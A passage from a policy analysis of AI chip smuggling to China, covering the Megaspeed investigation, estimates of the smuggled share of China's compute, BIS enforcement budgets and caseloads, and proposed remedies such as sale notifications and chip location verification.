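In December 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing chips there, though it did not say how many. It now says it has identified substantially all of them. Megaspeed says it follows US export controls. According to MEXC, Nvidia also said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, but C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

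Flaws in Nvidia's own records make its assurances less convincing. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia gave US officials a figure for its hardware partners' chip sales to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

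Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be. If the 50,000 chips missing from its sales count are the same 50,000 that its inspectors didn't find, the inspectors may have checked the servers against an incomplete list. In that case, Nvidia could have been sincere but wrong, though this wouldn't show where the chips were.

The GB300 shipment is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement that it blocked all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Commerce has since let Nvidia send parts and replacement components, but $787 million worth of new chips is unlikely to fall under that permission. The chips may have come from a server maker that bought them before the block. If so, a "no sell" list at Nvidia does little to stop deliveries already in the supply chain.

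In November 2026 Bloomberg found restricted chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder. According to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026), reporters read loan documents in which a Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 rack as security. They looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte had built it. Gigabyte later said it had shipped the server to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026). Another company listed a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200s at the same site.

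This is good evidence that restricted chips reached Shanghai, and that at least one rack went there after a sale to Malaysia. It is much weaker evidence about the missing 50,000 chips. A GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs, and 32 H200 servers would normally hold 256, so the site accounts for a few hundred chips. Nobody has publicly shown that any of them belonged to Megaspeed. Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation.

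The investigation has been slow. Commerce opened it in 2024, and in June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. Unnamed officials told the New York Times that Teter contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, had given permission. Commerce then halted its inquiry, according to the newspaper, as relayed in Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026). Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and the Department of Justice says only that it took the lead on the criminal case after the June inspection.

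Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, adds to the doubts about Nvidia's assurances. US officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. He says he never gave her sensitive information and did not believe she was a spy, and China denies the espionage claims.

Prosecutors have sent Nvidia subpoenas about Megaspeed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*. No charges or court filings were public as of 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Huang says Nvidia has found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but is still looking. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman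 and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

For now, reasonable estimates of the number of chips diverted in the Megaspeed case range from almost none to about 50,000, the same range as in Epoch AI's April model.

### Smuggled chips as a share of computing power

Even an exact count would not show whether smuggling is large, because that depends on what one compares it with. Published shares run from 3 percent to about a third:

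| Estimate | Compared with | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | Capacity for running models that China acquired in 2024 | 6 percent |
| Grunewald and Fist | Capacity for training models that China acquired in 2024 | 10 percent |
| Epoch AI | China's total computing power at the end of 2025 | about 33 percent |
| Epoch AI | The world's total computing power at the end of 2025 | about 3 percent |

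Grunewald and Fist compare one year's smuggling with one year's acquisitions. Legal H20 sales were large in 2024, which made the smuggled share smaller. The H20 is good for running models but poor for training them, which probably explains why the smuggled share of training capacity is higher.

Epoch AI compares all the AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 with all the AI chips China had at the end of 2025. By its estimates, smuggling tripled in 2025, while the legal supply of H20s stopped in April. Its higher share therefore reflects a different year as well as a different method.

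China's total is also uncertain. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, or about 1.9 million including smuggled chips. Zakaria's 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about 16 percent of ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million, half of Epoch AI's share. Epoch AI's own interval allows a share of anywhere from about 20 percent to 57 percent.

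The 3 percent figure implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents. On these numbers, smuggling increased China's computing power by more than half but raised its share of the world total only from about 5.5 percent to 8.5 percent. Nvidia's "drop in the bucket" is a fair description of smuggling relative to the world's supply of AI chips, but it is badly wrong relative to China's supply.

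### Whether smuggling defeats the controls

Those who think smuggling seriously undermines the controls can point to the type and quantity of chips involved. The controls aim above all to keep the best training chips out of China, but Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. Its median estimate of total smuggled computing power is comparable to what xAI, a leading US developer, had at the end of that year.

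Smuggled chips have also reached the buyers the US most wants to exclude. Huang told senators that Nvidia had argued in licence applications that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. The purchases C4ADS found, mostly by institutions with government and defence ties, suggest that such buyers still want American technology, although 56 chips are too few to amount to dependence.

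The comparison with xAI probably overstates how useful smuggling is. Training a large model takes many thousands of linked chips, but Chinese brokers mostly sell a few hundred to a few thousand at a time. A dozen companies with 5,000 chips each cannot train as large a model as one company with 60,000, unless they pool their chips. Large diversions like those alleged in the Supermicro case matter more for training than sales by dozens of small vendors, because they could equip a whole cluster.

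Chinese companies spent heavily on the weakened H20 while they could buy it legally, which is the best evidence that the controls still limit their access to advanced chips. They would hardly have spent so much if they could easily have smuggled in as many H100s as they wanted, though some no doubt preferred the H20 for running models.

The evidence from prices is less clear. Reporters found in 2024 that smuggled chips cost little more than chips sold in the United States, but Epoch AI says resale prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A buyer who pays double gets half as many chips for the same money, so the controls would limit even the companies that evade them.

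Both sides can be right about the numbers because they compare them with different baselines. Smuggling may have replaced a large share of the chips that the controls blocked. But without controls, Chinese companies would presumably have bought far more than 660,000 H100-equivalents, since they had the money and Nvidia wanted to sell. Nobody can observe how many they would have bought, so the size of the controls' effect is even harder to estimate than the amount of smuggling.

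Some critics worry more about legal sales than smuggling. Warren told the hearing that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, including to Chinese military companies. The figures for 2024 and early 2025 support her emphasis, since China imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, while Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2024 is 159,000. The figures no longer support it after the H20 trade stopped. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 is 480,000, compared with only about 40,000 licensed H200s so far.

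Remote access may well matter more than either. 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation into INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that rented the chips from an Indonesian firm, apparently without breaking any US rule. Megaspeed also rented to Chinese customers, including the technology company Alibaba. Even if Nvidia is right that none of Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs went missing, Chinese companies could have used many of them. Epoch AI's "third of China's total" is a share of the chips inside the country, so it excludes computing power that Chinese developers use remotely.

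However, the United States can act more easily on rented chips. The provider can cut off a customer, and the November 2026 rule gives BIS a way to make it do so. BIS has almost no way to recover a server once it is running in Shanghai.

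## The size and budget of the US agency that enforces the rules

BIS can do little about a server once it is inside China, so it has to stop the server on the way there or punish the people who sent it. Export Enforcement, the part of the bureau that investigates violations, does both. It covers every kind of export that BIS controls, including aircraft parts and ammunition as well as AI chips.

### From a lead to a penalty

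Export Enforcement employs criminal investigators, called special agents, and analysts who look for suspicious foreign buyers. Its leads come from intelligence, other agencies and especially American companies and universities, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*. Some exporters also report their own violations. Fewer than 3 percent of these disclosures had historically led to a civil penalty, according to *New Export Control Enforcement Guidance from BIS*, a client note from the law firm Winston & Strawn.

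Export control officers abroad check buyers before a licence is issued or look for the goods after they ship. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. An officer who finds goods missing at that stage can start a case but can't recover them. Officers posted abroad did about 88 percent of the checks. If there were 12 of them, as the budget document states, they averaged about 135 checks each that year, covering goods of all kinds.

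Agents in the United States made 705 detentions and 232 seizures of suspicious shipments in FY2025. The year before, BIS reported a similar number of detentions but more than 2,600 seizures. The drop in seizures is so steep that a change in counting may explain part of it.

If the evidence is strong enough, BIS can send a warning letter, impose a civil fine or bar a company from receiving US goods. Prison sentences require a prosecution by the Department of Justice, usually with BIS agents as investigators. In 2023 the Departments of Justice and Commerce set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to work on such cases. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, still listed the strike force among BIS's initiatives in June 2025.

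### Staff, money and caseload

In July 2026, Under Secretary Kessler told a House committee that enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress to more than double the enforcement unit's budget and staff.

| | FY2024 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Enforcement budget | $86 million | $122 million | $301 million |
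| Export Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement staff abroad | 12 (as of 2025) | 25 | 65 |
| Whole bureau's budget | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |

Only some of these positions are for agents. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about 150 agents in 2025. An average agent handled 26 cases and 19 leads that year, though the same budget document elsewhere gives 23 cases. FBI and Homeland Security agents who work on similar export cases typically have 6 to 10 cases. An earlier BIS enforcement chief complained that Homeland Security's investigations arm had more agents in Tampa, Florida, than BIS had in the whole country.

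The 12 export control officers abroad in 2025 worked from ten cities, including Singapore, Taipei, Beijing and Hong Kong. None was based in Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand, where several of the alleged smuggling routes run. Kessler's figure of 25 may include other staff, so the number of officers may not have doubled.

Both the White House and Congress have limited BIS's funding. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million, about a tenth of the bureau's funding. Senators from both parties objected, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. A few months later the administration requested $303 million for FY2026, an increase of $112 million. Congress approved a 23 percent increase, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. That brought the budget to $235 million, according to Mondaq's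 *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*, and gave BIS about two fifths of the increase the administration had requested.

For FY2027 the administration requested another $215 million for the bureau, most of it for enforcement. The request includes 290 more agents and 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* sets aside $414.2 million for the bureau, enough to cover 83 percent of the requested increase. But that bill appeared in November 2026, after the fiscal year had begun on 1 October, so BIS started the year without the extra money.

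### Whether enforcement funding fell

Grunewald and Fist put the 2024 enforcement budget at $55 million and found that enforcement funding had fallen in real terms. GAO found that BIS funding roughly doubled in nominal terms between FY2013 and FY2024 and rose 52 percent after inflation.

Part of the difference is that GAO counted the whole bureau. Of the 182 positions BIS added over the period, 104 went to a new office, separate from export control, that protects American technology supply chains from foreign adversaries. But Export Enforcement also grew, from 171 positions to 247, which is hard to reconcile with a real-terms cut.

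Grunewald and Fist probably counted only part of Export Enforcement's budget. The bureau's budget document lists $86 million for the unit in 2024, of which $54.7 million was for defence-related activities. If their $55 million figure is this defence-related share, the fall they found may apply only to that share.

BIS has no long-term workforce plan, so it is harder to judge whether the unit needs 669 positions. Its last plan, from 2016, was meant to guide budgets up to FY2022, but GAO found no mention of it in budget requests after FY2017. BIS told GAO that it had used a staffing model for a newer assessment in March 2024, but the material it provided did not include the model. About 9 percent of BIS positions were vacant at the end of FY2024, so it had some room to hire without a bigger budget.

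The caseload figures support a large increase. For FY2026, BIS requested 193 more agents and said they would bring the average down to between 6 and 10 cases per agent. At 23 cases each, 150 agents have about 3,450 cases, which would be 10 each for 343 agents. That is the top of BIS's range, and it assumes the new agents open no new cases, although finding more violations is a large part of the reason for hiring them.

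### Whether more agents would pay for themselves

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). By the bureau's own figures, penalties have averaged more than $3.3 million per agent per year since 2012, but almost $1.5 billion of the total came from two cases, against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and the disk-drive maker Seagate. Penalties were about $16 million in 2024, less than a fifth of Export Enforcement's budget, and $324 million in 2025, almost four times the 2024 budget. Whether agents cover their costs depends on a few very large cases, and doubling the number of agents won't necessarily double the number of such cases.

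Grunewald and Fist make a similar argument about chips, suggesting that fines on 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would pay for a larger budget. This is plausible, since 2,100 chips at about $50,000 each are worth $105 million. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so BIS could impose $210 million, nearly as much as the $215 million increase requested for FY2027.

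Collecting the money would be harder. A front company in Southeast Asia can close before BIS fines it, and BIS has little power over assets abroad. Most of the companies it fined in FY2025 were American. It mainly penalized Russian airlines with orders that cut them off from US goods, rather than with fines. To recover $210 million from chip smuggling, BIS would probably have to fine the server makers and distributors that supplied the front companies, which it is reportedly reluctant to do.

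Even the maximum fine may be too low to deter smugglers. If BIS detected a quarter of smuggling, the median rate in Epoch AI's model, and always imposed and collected a fine of twice the chips' value, the expected fine would be half their value. The resale prices Epoch AI reports can give smugglers a margin of 50 to 100 percent before costs, so a smuggler who worried only about fines would still break even or come out ahead. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that David Peters, the head of Export Enforcement, has also called the fines too low to punish and deter. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people whom US prosecutors can reach.

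Grunewald and Fist's other comparison, that smugglers can outspend BIS fifteen to one, is less useful. If it uses the $55 million figure, the ratio falls to about ten to one against the full 2024 budget and seven to one against the FY2026 budget. Smugglers also keep most of their profits and don't need to spend them on evasion. The alleged methods, such as shell companies, false labels and a hair dryer for loosening stickers, cost very little, so BIS would face much the same difficulty even if smugglers had little money.

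### What the penalties were for

The rise in penalties from 2024 to 2025 says almost nothing about AI chips. The $324 million consists of $108 million in civil penalties and $216 million in criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution. About three quarters came from two cases:

- **Cadence Design Systems**, an American maker of chip-design software, received a $95 million civil penalty and a $78 million criminal fine over exports to a Chinese military university. BIS suspended half of the civil penalty until Cadence paid the criminal one, so the government may have collected less than the headline total.
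- **A helicopter-parts fraud** involving the Philippines led to a forfeiture of $70 million.

The bureau's case tables for FY2025 list no AI-chip case. Of the 63 criminal convictions they describe, 28 involved guns, gun parts or ammunition. The tables leave out two sealed sentencings and everything after September 2025, so the 2025 total could still include a penalty for chip smuggling. But the largest 2026 fines that Kessler and the annual report highlight weren't for AI chips. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chip-making equipment, and a case against Bosch over microelectronics and automotive software ended in $36 million of penalties.

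Criminal cases are slow, which explains part of the gap. In the Supermicro case, even the defendant who has pleaded guilty is not due to be sentenced until September 2027. Penalties for smuggling in 2024 and 2025 could come years later.

### What money alone does not fix

More agents would help only if their superiors let them pursue cases. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes a CBS News report that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025. Investigators, frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others, began passing cases to the FBI. A former official said "cases died inside Commerce," according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026).

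The New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), gives a different reason for the transfer of the Megaspeed case. Its sources said officials moved the case to the Department of Justice quickly to protect it, because some agents thought Kessler's contact with Nvidia might have tainted it. According to Public Trust Tracker, the Justice Department had asked for the transfer. Both accounts rely largely on unnamed officials, and Commerce denies any impropriety. But if dozens of cases did stall, the small number of chip penalties is weaker evidence of a staff shortage than the caseload figures suggest.

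A second limit is that prosecutors in criminal cases must prove that a violation was wilful. Each company in the supply chain can say that it believed the next one's paperwork. Agents then need messages, recordings or a cooperating witness, and many of the people who could provide this evidence live abroad.

A third problem is that BIS can inspect sites in China only on terms the Chinese government accepts, though it has officers in Beijing and Hong Kong. Legal H200 sales add to those officers' work, since BIS now has to check whether Chinese buyers are following the conditions of their licences.

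BIS also relies on sellers to spot suspicious customers, but it seems to be doing less to help them do so. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that government training and outreach have slowed as penalties have risen. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also finds that Commerce is engaging less with industry. According to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, the FY2027 request does not address this.

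BIS still expanded some of its outreach to exporters. It answered 35,516 enquiries from them in FY2025, 4,755 more than the year before, and in May 2025 it published guidance on preventing the diversion of advanced chips. Outreach can help an honest distributor recognise a front company, but it doesn't stop a seller who knowingly takes part in the scheme, as prosecutors allege happened in the Supermicro case.

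### Proposed remedies

Several proposals would give BIS better information so that it could inspect fewer sites. Congress was still considering changes in late 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of export-control bills in April, including some on advanced chips. CSIS noted in September that pending legislation could raise fines. The Washington Sun reported in early December that lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill and seeking President Trump's approval.

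**Sale and transfer notifications** would require companies to tell BIS when restricted chips change hands. With a record of owners and serial numbers, an analyst could notice that a small firm had bought 2,000 servers without having a data centre. Notifications could also cover sales within the United States, which the Gatekeeper defendants allegedly exploited. The November 2026 rule does part of this by requiring licences and reports for exports to five higher-risk countries. But smugglers can file false notifications, and BIS would need staff to review the notifications it receives.

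**Location verification** would make false paperwork less useful. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require it for advanced chips. In one version, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

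- A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, could answer a server there in as little as 3 milliseconds.
- A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds.

A reply within 10 milliseconds would therefore show that the chip was not in Shanghai. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays. The key must also stay secret, or another device could answer in the chip's place.

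Such a check would have caught the dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case, because a dummy with a real serial number can't produce the signed reply. A smuggler could keep the real chips offline, but the missing replies would be a reason to investigate. Chips still in their boxes wouldn't reply either, so BIS would need a deadline for owners to connect them. A check that only reports a chip's location wouldn't stop the chip from working in China.

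**Rewards for whistleblowers** could help prosecutors prove intent by encouraging warehouse staff, freight agents and salespeople to hand over messages that investigators struggle to get. BIS's appropriation already allows "awards of compensation to informers", but payment depends on the bureau's discretion and budget. A programme that promised informants a share of any fine would give them a stronger reason to come forward. It would work best against companies with money in the United States, and much less well against front companies whose fines nobody can collect.
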